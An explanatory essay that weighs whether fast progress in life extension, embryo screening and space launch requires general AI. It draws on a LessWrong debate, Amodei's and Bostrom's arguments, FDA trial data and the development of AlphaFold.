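# Does fast progress in life extension, genetic screening and space launch have to wait for general AI?

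## The claim, where it was argued, and what its words mean

Life extension is the attempt to slow or reverse ageing so that people live longer in good health. Genetic screening of embryos lets parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) compare their embryos and pick one to implant. Space launch carries people and cargo into orbit and beyond. People have worked on all three for decades, and those who follow artificial intelligence disagree about whether the work can go fast without it. Some hold the AI-first claim, which is that progress in these fields will not become fast until there is general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Others think that current tools, together with AI built for single tasks, are enough. A third group thinks that human trials, regulation and money determine how fast the work goes, however capable AI is.

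The answer affects how quickly people should build general AI. Someone who believes the AI-first claim has a reason to build it sooner and accept more danger, because people whom life extension might have saved will die during each year of delay. The case for a pause in AI development is stronger if the claim is false, because a pause would then delay life extension much less.

### The exchange on LessWrong

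A comment thread from 2023 contains most of the dispute in brief. On 8 November of that year, a writer using the pseudonym Max H posted *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI* on LessWrong, a forum whose members write a great deal about AI and its dangers. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is the usual name there for general AI.) Max H had noticed that many people who fear AI also expect the world to stagnate or collapse without it. He answered with a list of things that might go well anyway, "at least for a while", including space technology, life extension, genetic engineering, nuclear power, prediction markets and land taxes. He argued for them only lightly. His example for space was SpaceX and its satellite internet service Starlink, and his example for life extension was Bryan Johnson, a rich man who experiments on his own body and publishes the results. He also wrote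 that some items were speculative and that he was not arguing that such a future was likely.

One commenter thought this was far too optimistic. They wrote that Johnson is improving his biomarkers, bodily measurements that correlate with ageing, but that nobody has shown these still track ageing once a person tries to improve them. A person has to grow old before anyone can tell whether an anti-ageing treatment worked, so each round of trial and error may take much of a lifetime. The commenter saw weak evidence that genetic screening somewhat lowers the odds of rare diseases, which they called "a far cry from selecting for higher IQ or stronger children". They were also pessimistic about space travel, partly because of a claim about SpaceX's dependence on government subsidies that another reader disputed at length. They concluded that the default outlook for most of these fields "seems hopeless",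 without much progress in our lifetimes.

Yet the same commenter made a concession that seriously weakens the AI-first claim. The commenter said AI could in theory predict what a life-extension drug will do, so that researchers would not have to wait for it to fail in people, but did not see why this should take general AI. The commenter thought "AlphaFold-7 or something of the likes" would probably help a lot. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It cannot do anything close to the range of work a person does, and the commenter was imagining a version several releases later.

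Another commenter argued, by contrast, that medicine needs more than general AI. This person expected human-level AI to solve every other problem on Max H's list, with space travel becoming trivial once AI can control robots, but thought the medical problems needed superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. In the commenter's view, medicine is harder because thousands of variables interact in an ageing body, more than any doctor can learn in a lifetime, and because an old person with partly treated ageing is like someone balancing on a ball bearing, whom any small disturbance can topple. Without advanced AI, the commenter expected the next 60 to 100 years to look like the last 60, and put odds of 999 to 1 on Max H seeing no more than that. Life extension would come only after perhaps ten generations of trial and error and some 80 billion deaths. The 80 billion is ten generations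 multiplied by roughly the present world population, and the ten is a guess, so the estimate deserves less attention than the explanation of why ageing is hard.

Max H did not really disagree with most of the objections, and he agreed that general AI is necessary for a good future "eventually", but he doubted the deadlines. People who think the world needs general AI tend to attach a time limit to that need, openly or not, and he thought those limits might be too short. He and his critics therefore largely agreed on whether general AI is needed and differed mostly on how soon. The thread never settled how soon, because its participants did not define "AI", "need" or "progress". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have made more careful arguments on the AI-first side, but those three words must be defined before anyone can judge their arguments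 too.

### Which AI

General AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Amodei calls something close to this "powerful AI". Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and science about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities. Specialised AI is AI for one kind of task, and AlphaFold is the standard example.

A handful of specialised systems might transform biology without any of them being general, and a general system might exist for years but transform little if laws or costs kept people from using it. The essay Keep The Future Human, whose author opposes building general AI, notes that many system designs are possible between the specialised and the general. It adds that narrow systems are already superhuman at their particular tasks and can greatly speed up other technologies "without AGI". Language models that can write, program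 and answer questions in many subjects are somewhere between the two, and people disagree about when such a system will count as general AI.

If the AlphaFold descendant described in the LessWrong comment were built and worked, the sentence "life extension needs AI" would be true of specialised AI but false of general AI, and it would give no reason to hurry towards general AI. The commenter who made the concession also wrote, a few replies later, that nobody should expect much progress in space tourism "without AI advancements". That condition is much weaker than general AI, since a better autopilot would meet it, so the remark does not commit the commenter to the AI-first claim for space.

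If AI is called "transformative" when it makes science much faster, then "science will not get much faster through AI until transformative AI arrives" is true by definition, and no evidence about rockets or embryos could disprove it. The AI-first claim is worth testing only if it is about general AI, which people can recognise by its abilities before they know what it will do for medicine.

The hope behind the claim is an old one in the AI industry. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, put it as "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", which *Positive visions for AI* quotes as the company's founding idea. DeepMind also built AlphaFold, which helps biologists, without first solving intelligence.

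### Three readings of "must"

"General AI must come first" can mean that fast progress is impossible without it. A late comment under Max H's post comes close to this: "No AGI = guaranteed death within 200 years." One clear case of fast progress by people with ordinary tools and specialised AI would refute this claim, but only for the field in which it happened, since cheap rockets are no evidence about ageing. Few people hold this view when pressed. Even the commenter who offered odds of 999 to 1 expected human researchers to lengthen lives gradually, over generations.

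That commenter meant the weaker claim that progress without general AI is possible but too slow for people now alive. A single success does not refute this. Evidence against it has to show how fast the field is moving, how many steps remain, and the minimum time each step takes. If the steps add up to 25 years, the claim is false for most people of 30 and true for most people of 80, so anyone who makes it should say whose lifetime they mean. They should also state the goal, because current methods could easily be fast enough to add five healthy years but far too slow to end ageing.

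The mildest reading is a comparison: progress without general AI is possible, perhaps even within our lifetimes, but much slower than progress with it. In *On plans for a functional society*, a dialogue that kave published on LessWrong in December 2023, one of the two speakers gives the reasoning. Research on ageing is important, but "it might actually be faster" to build an artificial scientist that is aligned (one that reliably does what people want) and let it solve ageing. Write D for the years that human researchers would need to solve the problem directly, W for the years until the artificial scientist exists, and A for the years it would then need. Going by way of AI is quicker when

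W + A < D.

If, for illustration, D is 40, W is 5 and A is 15, the AI route takes 20 years, compared with 40 without it. The speaker then says "that belief flips" if making the artificial scientist safe requires a thirty-year pause. In the example, the pause raises W to 35 and the AI route to 50 years, so it makes sense for people to get on with the biology themselves.

Evidence that W is long, because general AI is far off or because governments hold it back, would count against the comparative reading. So would evidence that A is nearly as long as D, which would be true if most of the time in a field goes on something that intelligence does not shorten, such as waiting to see whether patients stay well. Such a step is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits the speed of the whole process, so speeding up the other steps helps little.

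The inequality also omits the effect that one route can have on the other. Both can be pursued at once, and what human researchers learn in the meantime may shorten A, because the artificial scientist would start from better data. Even if the comparative reading is true, it doesn't show that anything has to wait, since general AI might double the speed of a field that was already moving fast. The comparative reading is therefore the easiest to believe and the least useful for arguing that these fields will progress slowly until general AI arrives.

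### What counts as fast

The critic in the LessWrong thread judged space travel by whether a private person can choose to fly to the Moon, which is a demanding standard. More than fifty years after people first landed there, no private person can, so by this standard there has been no progress at all. Someone who buys satellite launches, judging by price, might reach the opposite conclusion.

The inflation-adjusted cost of putting one kilogram into orbit is a better measure than a ticket to the Moon because people can track it from year to year and nearly everything else they want from space depends on it, including tourism and Mars. However, the price a customer pays is not the same as what the launch costs the company, and a company with few rivals can keep its savings instead of lowering its prices. A trip to Mars also requires landing craft and life support, which cheap launch does not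 provide.

Progress in embryo screening has to be measured by both predictive power and use. The tests that matter most to the dispute rely on polygenic scores, which predict a trait or disease risk by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. A score's predictive power is the share of the differences between people that it accounts for. The fair test is how well the score distinguishes between siblings, since parents are choosing among sibling embryos. Use is the number of parents who have the test done and act on the result.

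Max H's experience shows why both availability and size of effect have to be considered. In a later comment, he described going through IVF with his wife in 2024. Two cycles gave 21 eggs, 10 of which became embryos. Ordinary chromosome testing ruled out 5 of those, and the couple had the other 5 scored. He called the technology "basically ready and practical now", but described the greatest possible benefit as "pretty mild", at 2.3 bits of selection. That figure is the base-2 logarithm of 5, and it measures how much choice there is in picking one embryo from five. Ten usable embryos would have given 3.3 bits, and no improvement in the score would have changed either number.

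The measure of progress in life extension is the number of years of healthy life gained per calendar year. If people could expect 65 healthy years in 2020 and 67 in 2030, the rate would be 0.2. At a rate of 1, the healthy years that an average person has left would stop shrinking as time passed, which enthusiasts call longevity escape velocity. The average can rise for reasons unconnected with ageing, such as fewer deaths in infancy or less smoking, so gains among people already past 60 are better evidence of life extension. A drug that slows ageing in 50-year-olds may take twenty or thirty years to affect the statistics. Because of this payback lag, the time between an advance and its benefit reaching anyone, laboratories could have made advances even if the statistics show no gains today.

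None of these numbers has a natural threshold for fast progress. The least arbitrary test is whether a cost is falling, or healthy lifespan is growing, clearly faster than in the field's earlier decades.

### How a drug gets tested in people

A drug against ageing, like any new drug, has to go through trials in people before doctors can prescribe it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees these trials. Developers first send the agency their animal data and study plans, and it has 30 days to respond. The trials then have three phases. The table takes each phase's purpose from the federal rule, eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, and its size and length from *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research.

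| Phase | What researchers want to learn | People | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the drug does in the body, what dose people tolerate, what the side effects are | 20 to 100 | Several months |
| 2 | Whether it seems to work in patients with the disease, and its common short-term risks | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years |
| 3 | Whether the benefit is real and outweighs the risks, including rare or slow ones | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years |

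Each phase makes the next one possible. Researchers need the dose from phase 1 to design a sensible phase 2, and the few hundred patients in phase 2 are too few to settle whether a drug helps, so phase 3 is much larger. The FDA estimates that about 70 percent of drugs get through phase 1 and about 33 percent of those get through phase 2, so more than three in four drop out before the largest trials begin. Its figure for phase 3, 25 to 30 percent, is well below industry counts. Run one after another, the phases take about two to seven years, not counting the gaps between them, though the eCFR text allows them to overlap. After approval, phase 4 studies follow several thousand patients to catch harms that the earlier trials missed.

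The FDA's guide still calls for data from two large controlled trials, but it is out of date. In February 2026, BioPharma Dive reported, the agency's leaders announced that one pivotal trial, the kind that decides approval, would generally be enough. The two-trial standard dated from the 1960s, and many recent drugs had already been approved without meeting it. The change should increase throughput (the number of drugs tested each year) more than it reduces latency (the time one drug takes from start to finish), because companies can often run two trials at the same time and the remaining trial takes as long as before.

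A trial can be shorter if it uses a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome that matters. For example, researchers can measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Under the accelerated approval pathway, a company can win approval on a surrogate and confirm the benefit in a later trial. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* dates the pathway to 1992. Surrogates are attractive in ageing research because few healthy 50-year-olds would die during a four-year trial. But a surrogate is useful only if improving it also improves the outcome it stands in for, and the LessWrong commenter doubted that this was true of Bryan Johnson's biomarkers.

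## The case that general AI must come first

People who expect slow progress without general AI mostly blame research rather than trials. They think the world will have too few researchers, or that the remaining problems are too hard for humans to solve. Amodei estimates how much general AI would speed up biology, and Bostrom calculates how much danger people should accept to get general AI sooner.

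### More researchers for each advance

The argument from stagnation starts with a piece of accounting. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split economic growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that across many industries, products and firms, the number of researchers is rising substantially while their productivity, meaning the percentage growth that the average researcher produces, is falling sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

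The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an early version of the work, reports that chip research productivity falls by about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, chip companies need 7.3 percent more researchers every year, or twice as many every ten years, to keep chips improving at the same pace. David Warsh, in *The great productivity stagnation*, quotes the economists' finding that research productivity in the United States as a whole halves every 13 years. The country would therefore need eight times as many researchers after 39 years for the same growth.

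Those researchers have to come from somewhere. A country can train a larger share of its people for research, but only up to a point, and after that the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population. Many forecasters expect the world's population to start shrinking this century. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, has worked out what then happens to growth. Call the level of technology A and the number of researchers S, and suppose that ideas get harder to find as A rises:

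growth rate of A = c × S / A^β

Here c is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If S keeps growing, so does technology. If S stays level, technology still improves, but more and more slowly. If S shrinks by a fixed fraction η each year, technology never gets past a ceiling:

highest A / present A = (1 + β × g / η)^(1/β)

where g is the present growth rate. Take g as 1.8 percent and β as 3, which is about what the 13-year halving implies, and let the number of researchers fall by 1 percent a year. The ceiling is then 1.86 times the present level. The world would get only as much further progress, in all the time to come, as it would get in 35 years of growth at the present rate.

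In this model, an artificial researcher is as good as a human one, and nobody has to raise and educate it. One commenter under Max H's post wanted general AI because the supply of intelligence would then no longer depend on the birth rate. Reaching a higher level of technology in the model takes a fixed total of researcher-years, so ten times as many researchers would get there in a tenth of the time. But that follows only because the model has no input other than researchers' time. Adding researchers would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for four years.

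The argument is sound, but it only weakly supports the claim that general AI must come first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is about how much research effort progress takes, and a field that needs a lot of effort can still move fast. Chip density kept doubling over the same decades that chip research became 18 times less productive, because companies kept hiring researchers. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay explaining the economists' work to non-economists, accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that this alone brings stagnation. Ageing research is also small enough to grow for a long time by recruiting from other fields, even if the total number of scientists falls.

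The argument also has little bearing on the next 20 years, because populations shrink over decades. It is a reason to want artificial researchers at some point this century, but they don't have to be general. A specialised tool that doubles what each biologist gets done has the same effect on the equation as doubling the number of biologists.

### Too many variables for a human mind

The commenter who offered Max H odds of 999 to 1 worried less about the number of researchers than about what people can understand. Keeping a very old person alive, in this view, would take constant monitoring and an implant that releases drugs, including new ones invented on demand to suit the patient's genes. Every patient would need an expert better than any living doctor, and medical schools can't produce experts on that scale. The commenter also had a political reason for wanting superintelligence, since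 regulators would let AI take over such decisions only if it were overwhelmingly and obviously better than people.

No doctor can keep thousands of interacting variables in mind, but no engineer understands every part of an airliner either. Airliners fly because thousands of engineers each understand some of the parts. The commenter therefore needs a stronger premise, that ageing cannot be divided up in this way because every part affects every other. That may be true, but the commenter only asserts it. A machine that handles thousands of variables also need not be general. AlphaFold is not general, and it succeeded where decades of careful physical modelling by people had not.

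The AI may also be unable to handle this complexity, which Amodei lists among the limits on what intelligence can do. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly. If an old body is as unstable as a person balancing on a ball bearing, even a superintelligence might not be able to predict its health ten years ahead.

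The commenter could reply that the implant does not have to predict so far ahead, because it only has to notice each small disturbance and correct it before it grows. This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for superintelligence. Some fighter aircraft are too unstable for any pilot to fly unaided, and quite simple flight computers keep them steady with many small corrections a second. Engineers could build those computers because they knew how the aircraft would respond to each correction. Nobody knows this about an ageing body, and finding out takes experiments. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, an essay responding to Amodei, concentrates on two obstacles, the speed of experiments and the complexity of biology, for a similar reason. Its author wants to remove them so that researchers can collect the data for a "virtual cell", a specialised AI model on which they could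 run experiments.

The same commenter thought space travel required only human-level AI. Robots controlled by such an AI, the commenter said, could do nearly all the world's manufacturing and maintenance, and could turn an empty field into a new Hong Kong in a year by assembling large folding modules. Rockets would presumably become cheap along with everything else that workers are now paid to build. If the robots work as described, this is a good reason to think that general AI would be enough to make space travel cheap, but it does not show that rockets must stay expensive until then.

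### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in ten

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) gives the fullest account of how general AI could speed up medicine. He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work by itself for days or weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. He imagines millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and asks what they would do for biology, his former field.

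Amodei starts with the limits on what extra intelligence can do. It helps little where something else is scarce, just as hiring pilots helps little when an air force is out of planes. In biology, good data are scarce and experiments are slow. An experiment can take days or weeks in cells, months in animals and years in people. Many biologists have therefore concluded that AI can analyse their data but cannot give them better data. Amodei thinks they have the wrong kind of AI in mind. He means a "virtual biologist" that decides which experiments to run, directs robots or human staff as a professor directs graduate students, and invents new ways of measuring things.

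The central step in Amodei's argument is his estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. The discoveries are usually broad tools for measuring or altering living things, and include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He thinks that having many more talented researchers could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold.

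His evidence is historical. A small number of people make these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the projects were cheap and looked unpromising at first, so money was not the main factor. Some discoveries came much later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries also do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once. If AI raises the rate tenfold, biology makes its next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

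Why not a hundred years in one? Amodei gives two reasons. Some discoveries need earlier ones, and experiments take time. To fit a century into a year, researchers would have to get a great many things right at the first attempt, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and laboratories. He expects a fixed delay that no amount of intelligence removes, with a great deal of work going on in parallel around it. His view amounts to a simple formula:

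time needed = L + P / k

Progress takes L + P/k years, where P is the amount of progress in ordinary years, k is how much faster AI does the work that can be sped up, and L is the fixed delay. This explains why Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, though both are at least a hundredfold speed-up. If L is 3 years and k is 200, a thousand years of progress takes 8 years and a hundred takes 3.5. The weak point is that L stays the same for both. A thousand years of biology would presumably contain longer chains of discoveries that build on one another than a hundred years would, and each discovery in a chain adds its own delay.

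Amodei does not think clinical trials would make his forecast wrong. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months because the vaccines worked very well, and he thinks about a year per drug would fit his timetable. But people catch COVID within months, so a vaccine trial can count infections quickly, while ageing takes decades. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty and guesses that ageing research most needs biomarkers that stay reliable when people try to improve them, which the critic of Bryan Johnson said were missing. In a footnote, he adds that scientists might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it.

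The tenfold figure is a guess, as he says. The CRISPR story is weaker support for it than it seems, because biologists spent some of the 25 years waiting for data. Matching CRISPR sequences to virus genomes helped them work out that bacteria use CRISPR against viruses, but few of those genomes were available in the 1980s, so even a brilliant scientist in 1990 could not have looked up the matches. Successful discoveries are also a biased sample, since nobody keeps a list of the equally clever ideas that failed.

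Even if Amodei is right about all of it, he has shown that general AI would be enough to make biology fast, not that it is necessary. He forecasts that AI will deliver early what human biologists "would have achieved" anyway. He notes that deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half, and he expects people to cure or prevent most mental illness within a century even without AI. He also says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, enough to eliminate most cancer this century.

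If the cancer death rate kept falling by 2 percent a year, it would be about 22 percent of its 2024 level in 2100. A 95 percent cut, which Amodei thinks possible with AI, would take until about 2170. That is real progress, but far too slow for most people now alive. His essay therefore supports the comparative reading of the AI-first claim and, for cancer, lends some support to the reading about present lifetimes.

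He is less convincing on lifespan. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and he calls a second doubling, to 150, "on trend". But he acknowledges that most of the first doubling came from fewer children dying, and a country can make that gain only once.

Amodei also expects that much better embryo screening will prevent most genetic disease. He does not say why this would need powerful AI. The first item on his list of possible discoveries is general AI helping people to make more specialised tools like AlphaFold. He leaves out space travel because he thinks talk of it makes people take the subject less seriously.

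### What it costs to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases an argument about when to build superintelligence on the prospect of life extension. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could develop therapies that restore the old to youthful health. For this paper, he counts only the interests of people already alive.

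His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives people more expected years if

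(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97 percent. By this calculation, people should accept a 95 percent chance of immediate death.

The AI-first claim is built into this inequality. The 40 stands for every future without superintelligence, so Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation comes only with superintelligence. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Bostrom calculates the upper two rows, and the lower two apply his formula to cases in which human medicine does better.

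| Assumption | Years left without superintelligence | Years left with it | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only superintelligence brings rejuvenation | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| Superintelligence adds just 20 years | 40 | 60 | 33% |
| Human medicine gets halfway | 700 | 1,400 | 50% |
| Human medicine gets all the way | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0% |

Modest medical progress hardly matters here. If human researchers added 20 years to everyone's life, the limit would fall only from 97 to 96 percent. But nobody has to choose between now and never, and modest progress matters much more once people can wait for the technology to become safer. Bostrom's next model gives the best waiting time as

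t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8 months. With a 50 percent risk it is 9.4 years. Now suppose that ordinary medicine halved the death rate, m₀. The same formula gives 6.6 years and 15.3 years. People who expect medicine to improve without superintelligence should therefore be more patient, even if they expect nothing like a cure for ageing.

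Critics have mostly attacked the values behind the model. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that superintelligence would probably bring radical life extension if people could align it. He objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, most of what living people care about besides their own well-being, and the question of consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom, replying to similar complaints under the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, said he does not endorse this viewpoint as the whole of ethics and wanted to work out what one part of a more complicated view implies. He also said he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high.

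The advice to hurry depends on people being almost entirely selfish. One reader tested how much neglecting future generations matters by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for them. In the case with a 20 percent risk, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6 percent. The people who waited could still expect about 1,000 years of life.

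Another reader asked who would get the treatments. If only 3,000 billionaires got them and lived for 1,400 years, the world's average lifespan would rise by less than five hours.

Bostrom considers medical progress before the launch of superintelligence in a section on shifting death rates. He doubts that AI just short of general AI would save many lives quickly, because new treatments "must pass through extensive clinical trials" and then take time to spread around the world. Yet in his model the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 immediately after launch, so he includes the delay from trials only for medicine developed without superintelligence. A superintelligence might shorten trials by predicting their results, or invent treatments so effective that small trials suffice, but he doesn't argue for either. He does say that treating launch as a single moment is a simplification.

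Whether a long queue for trials matters depends on how much people care about the distant future. Suppose that rejuvenation reaches people 20 years after a successful AI launch. In Bostrom's simplest model, about 39 percent of people would die before the treatments arrived, and life expectancy after a successful launch would drop from 1,400 years to about 865. The highest acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 95 percent, because 865 years is still far more than the 40 that people could expect without a launch. Bostrom also runs versions in which people discount the future by 3 percent a year, so that a year of life counts for less the later it comes. With that discount, and no difference in the quality of life, the 20-year delay would lower the highest acceptable risk from 44 to 21 percent.

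In the same section, Bostrom concedes that if a medical breakthrough came without general AI, especially an effective treatment for ageing, the best launch date for AI "could be pushed out considerably". The breakthrough could come from specialised AI or from medicine with no AI at all, and confidently expecting it would be enough to justify a delay. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with fewer deaths than ten years would bring at the present rate, since five of those years would pass at the full rate and 45 at a tenth of it.

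His more detailed calculations give smaller changes. In one scenario, general AI is ready now and carries a 50 percent risk. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 even without launching general AI, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discounted the future by 1.5 percent a year instead of 3. The pauses stay fairly short because he assumes that safety research progresses fastest soon after general AI exists, and because discounting makes people impatient for the better life he expects after the launch.

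Bostrom tries eight different schedules for progress in AI safety but, as a reader on LessWrong pointed out, never estimates the probability that biotechnology will extend lives without superintelligence in the next 20 to 40 years. He says this could change the answer a great deal. In the same discussion, he wrote that technical progress in longevity medicine "has been slow" and that AI might speed it up even short of full superintelligence, but he gave no figures for either claim.

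## The case that current tools and specialised AI are enough

Some people think that biotechnology is quite likely to extend lives without superintelligence, and that space launch and embryo screening need general AI even less. Max H gave a general reason for this optimism, and AlphaFold is the best evidence for it.

### Progress that builds on itself

Max H wrote that progress "tends to snowball, as long as there's no catastrophe to stop it". An advance in one field often supplies tools or data to another. For example, cheap gene sequencing helped people study ageing, score embryos and predict the shapes of proteins. If this continues for several decades, the next 60 years will bring more progress than the last 60.

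Bloom and colleagues measured a fall in research productivity, which is evidence against the snowball argument. Progress speeds up only if new tools make research easier more quickly than the remaining problems make it harder, and in the economy as a whole they have not. The argument is more convincing for a young field such as ageing research, where a new tool can still open up work that nobody has tried.

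Max H also accused his critics of a double standard. They called life extension and space travel hopeless, yet many people who talk this way expect someone to build general AI, make it safe and use it to solve the same problems. He borrowed Richard Dawkins's line that everyone is an atheist about most gods and some people go one god further. Max H said he extends his pessimism "one technology further", to most plans for safe general AI.

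The comparison is fair in at least one respect. The critic of Bryan Johnson complained that researchers can't learn by trial and error when each trial takes a lifetime. Anyone trying to make superintelligence safe may have a worse problem, since a failed first attempt could leave nobody to make a second. But people can have good reasons to trust one technology more than another. AI has improved very quickly, while nobody has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in humans. A critic could also be consistent by being pessimistic about both. So the argument weakens the case for rushing to general AI, but we can't infer much from it about how fast medicine will advance without general AI.

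### A predictor does not have to write books

Engineers have already made launches much cheaper with reusable rockets, and clinics already sell polygenic scores, so the dispute over specialised AI is mostly about medicine. In an online exchange about whether anyone now alive could reach 200, one participant argued that medical breakthroughs require highly specialised tools like AlphaFold, which will never seek power, rather than an agent that can also write books or book a flight. An ageing researcher replied that without general AI the chance of anyone now alive reaching 200 rounds to zero. Another participant guessed that this was because people would not know the right questions to ask or which specialised systems to build without general AI. The first participant answered that an AI no cleverer than a human would, by definition, be no better at finding the questions.

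This answer leaves out Amodei's point that such an AI could run as millions of copies, though tools that make each biologist more productive have a similar effect. The argument for specialised AI is stronger when it rests on choosing drugs more accurately. By the FDA's estimates, about 23 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 2, and another 47 fail in phase 2. If a program could identify half of those 47 failures beforehand without rejecting any good drugs, and companies replaced them with other candidates screened the same way, about 30 in every 100 would get through phase 2. More drugs would succeed each year, although each would take as long to test as it does now.

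In 2022, Jack Scannell and colleagues compared two periods of antibacterial drug discovery. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in living animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets and had less success. The animal tests predicted a drug's effect in patients much better, which more than made up for testing far fewer compounds.

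In ageing research, *Artificial intelligence in life extension* identifies three promising uses for specialised AI: finding combinations of drugs that slow ageing, detecting biomarkers of ageing, and tailoring treatments to each person. Amodei also thinks better biomarkers are what the field most needs. But the paper treats these advances partly as a way for people to survive until stronger AI arrives, so it does not quite argue that specialised AI is enough.

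### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that finding one shape by experiment takes months to years. Scientists had by then found the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. If each took one scientist six months, that was 50,000 years of work. Predicting the shape from the sequence alone had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

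Simulating the physics of folding takes too much computing for most proteins. AlphaFold 2, described in a 2021 paper, instead uses evidence from evolution and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes that scientists have worked out. The program first collects related sequences from other organisms. If two amino acids far apart in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one has to fit a change in the other.

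A neural network turns these clues into a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It refines the table through 48 layers, comparing amino acids in threes to keep the entries consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. A second part of the network then places the atoms in space. The system runs its answer through the network several more times to improve it, and gives each amino acid a confidence score.

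The DeepMind team also expanded its training data by having an early version of the network predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences. The team then trained a new version on the most confident of these predictions along with the experimental structures.

AlphaFold was tested in CASP, a contest held every two years that uses proteins whose shapes scientists have recently found but not yet published. In 2020 its median error in the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. On a graphics processor, AlphaFold now predicts the shape of a protein with 384 amino acids in about a minute.

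After decades of experiments, scientists had found the structure of only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. AlphaFold predicted structures for nearly all human proteins. DeepMind and a European research institute then put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database, which had drawn about 4.5 million users by late 2025, according to Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*.

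AlphaFold is strong evidence against the idea that hard scientific problems have to wait for general AI. DeepMind trained it in about 11 days on 128 processor cores, and it can only predict the shapes of proteins. But people did much of the work before the training began, since AlphaFold was built on decades of experimental work on protein structures (Rothman 2023, *Starting at Go*).

### From a shape to a medicine

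Drug developers must choose a protein that drives a disease, find a molecule that acts on it, check that the molecule reaches the right tissue without doing harm elsewhere, and then test it in people. Predicting the protein's shape helps mostly with finding the molecule. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who studies protein structure, thought AlphaFold 2 would probably not change drug discovery in the short term, because most of the cost comes later.

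Even the shape AlphaFold predicts may not be good enough. *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that AlphaFold poorly models how proteins move as they work, the chemical tags that cells attach to finished proteins, and the proteins in cell membranes, which about half of today's drugs target.

AlphaFold 3 dealt with part of the problem by predicting how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most pills. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, tested it on 428 pairs of a protein and a small molecule. It clearly beat the standard programs, even though they had the protein's solved structure and AlphaFold 3 had only its sequence. A team that included human experts still did better on RNA.

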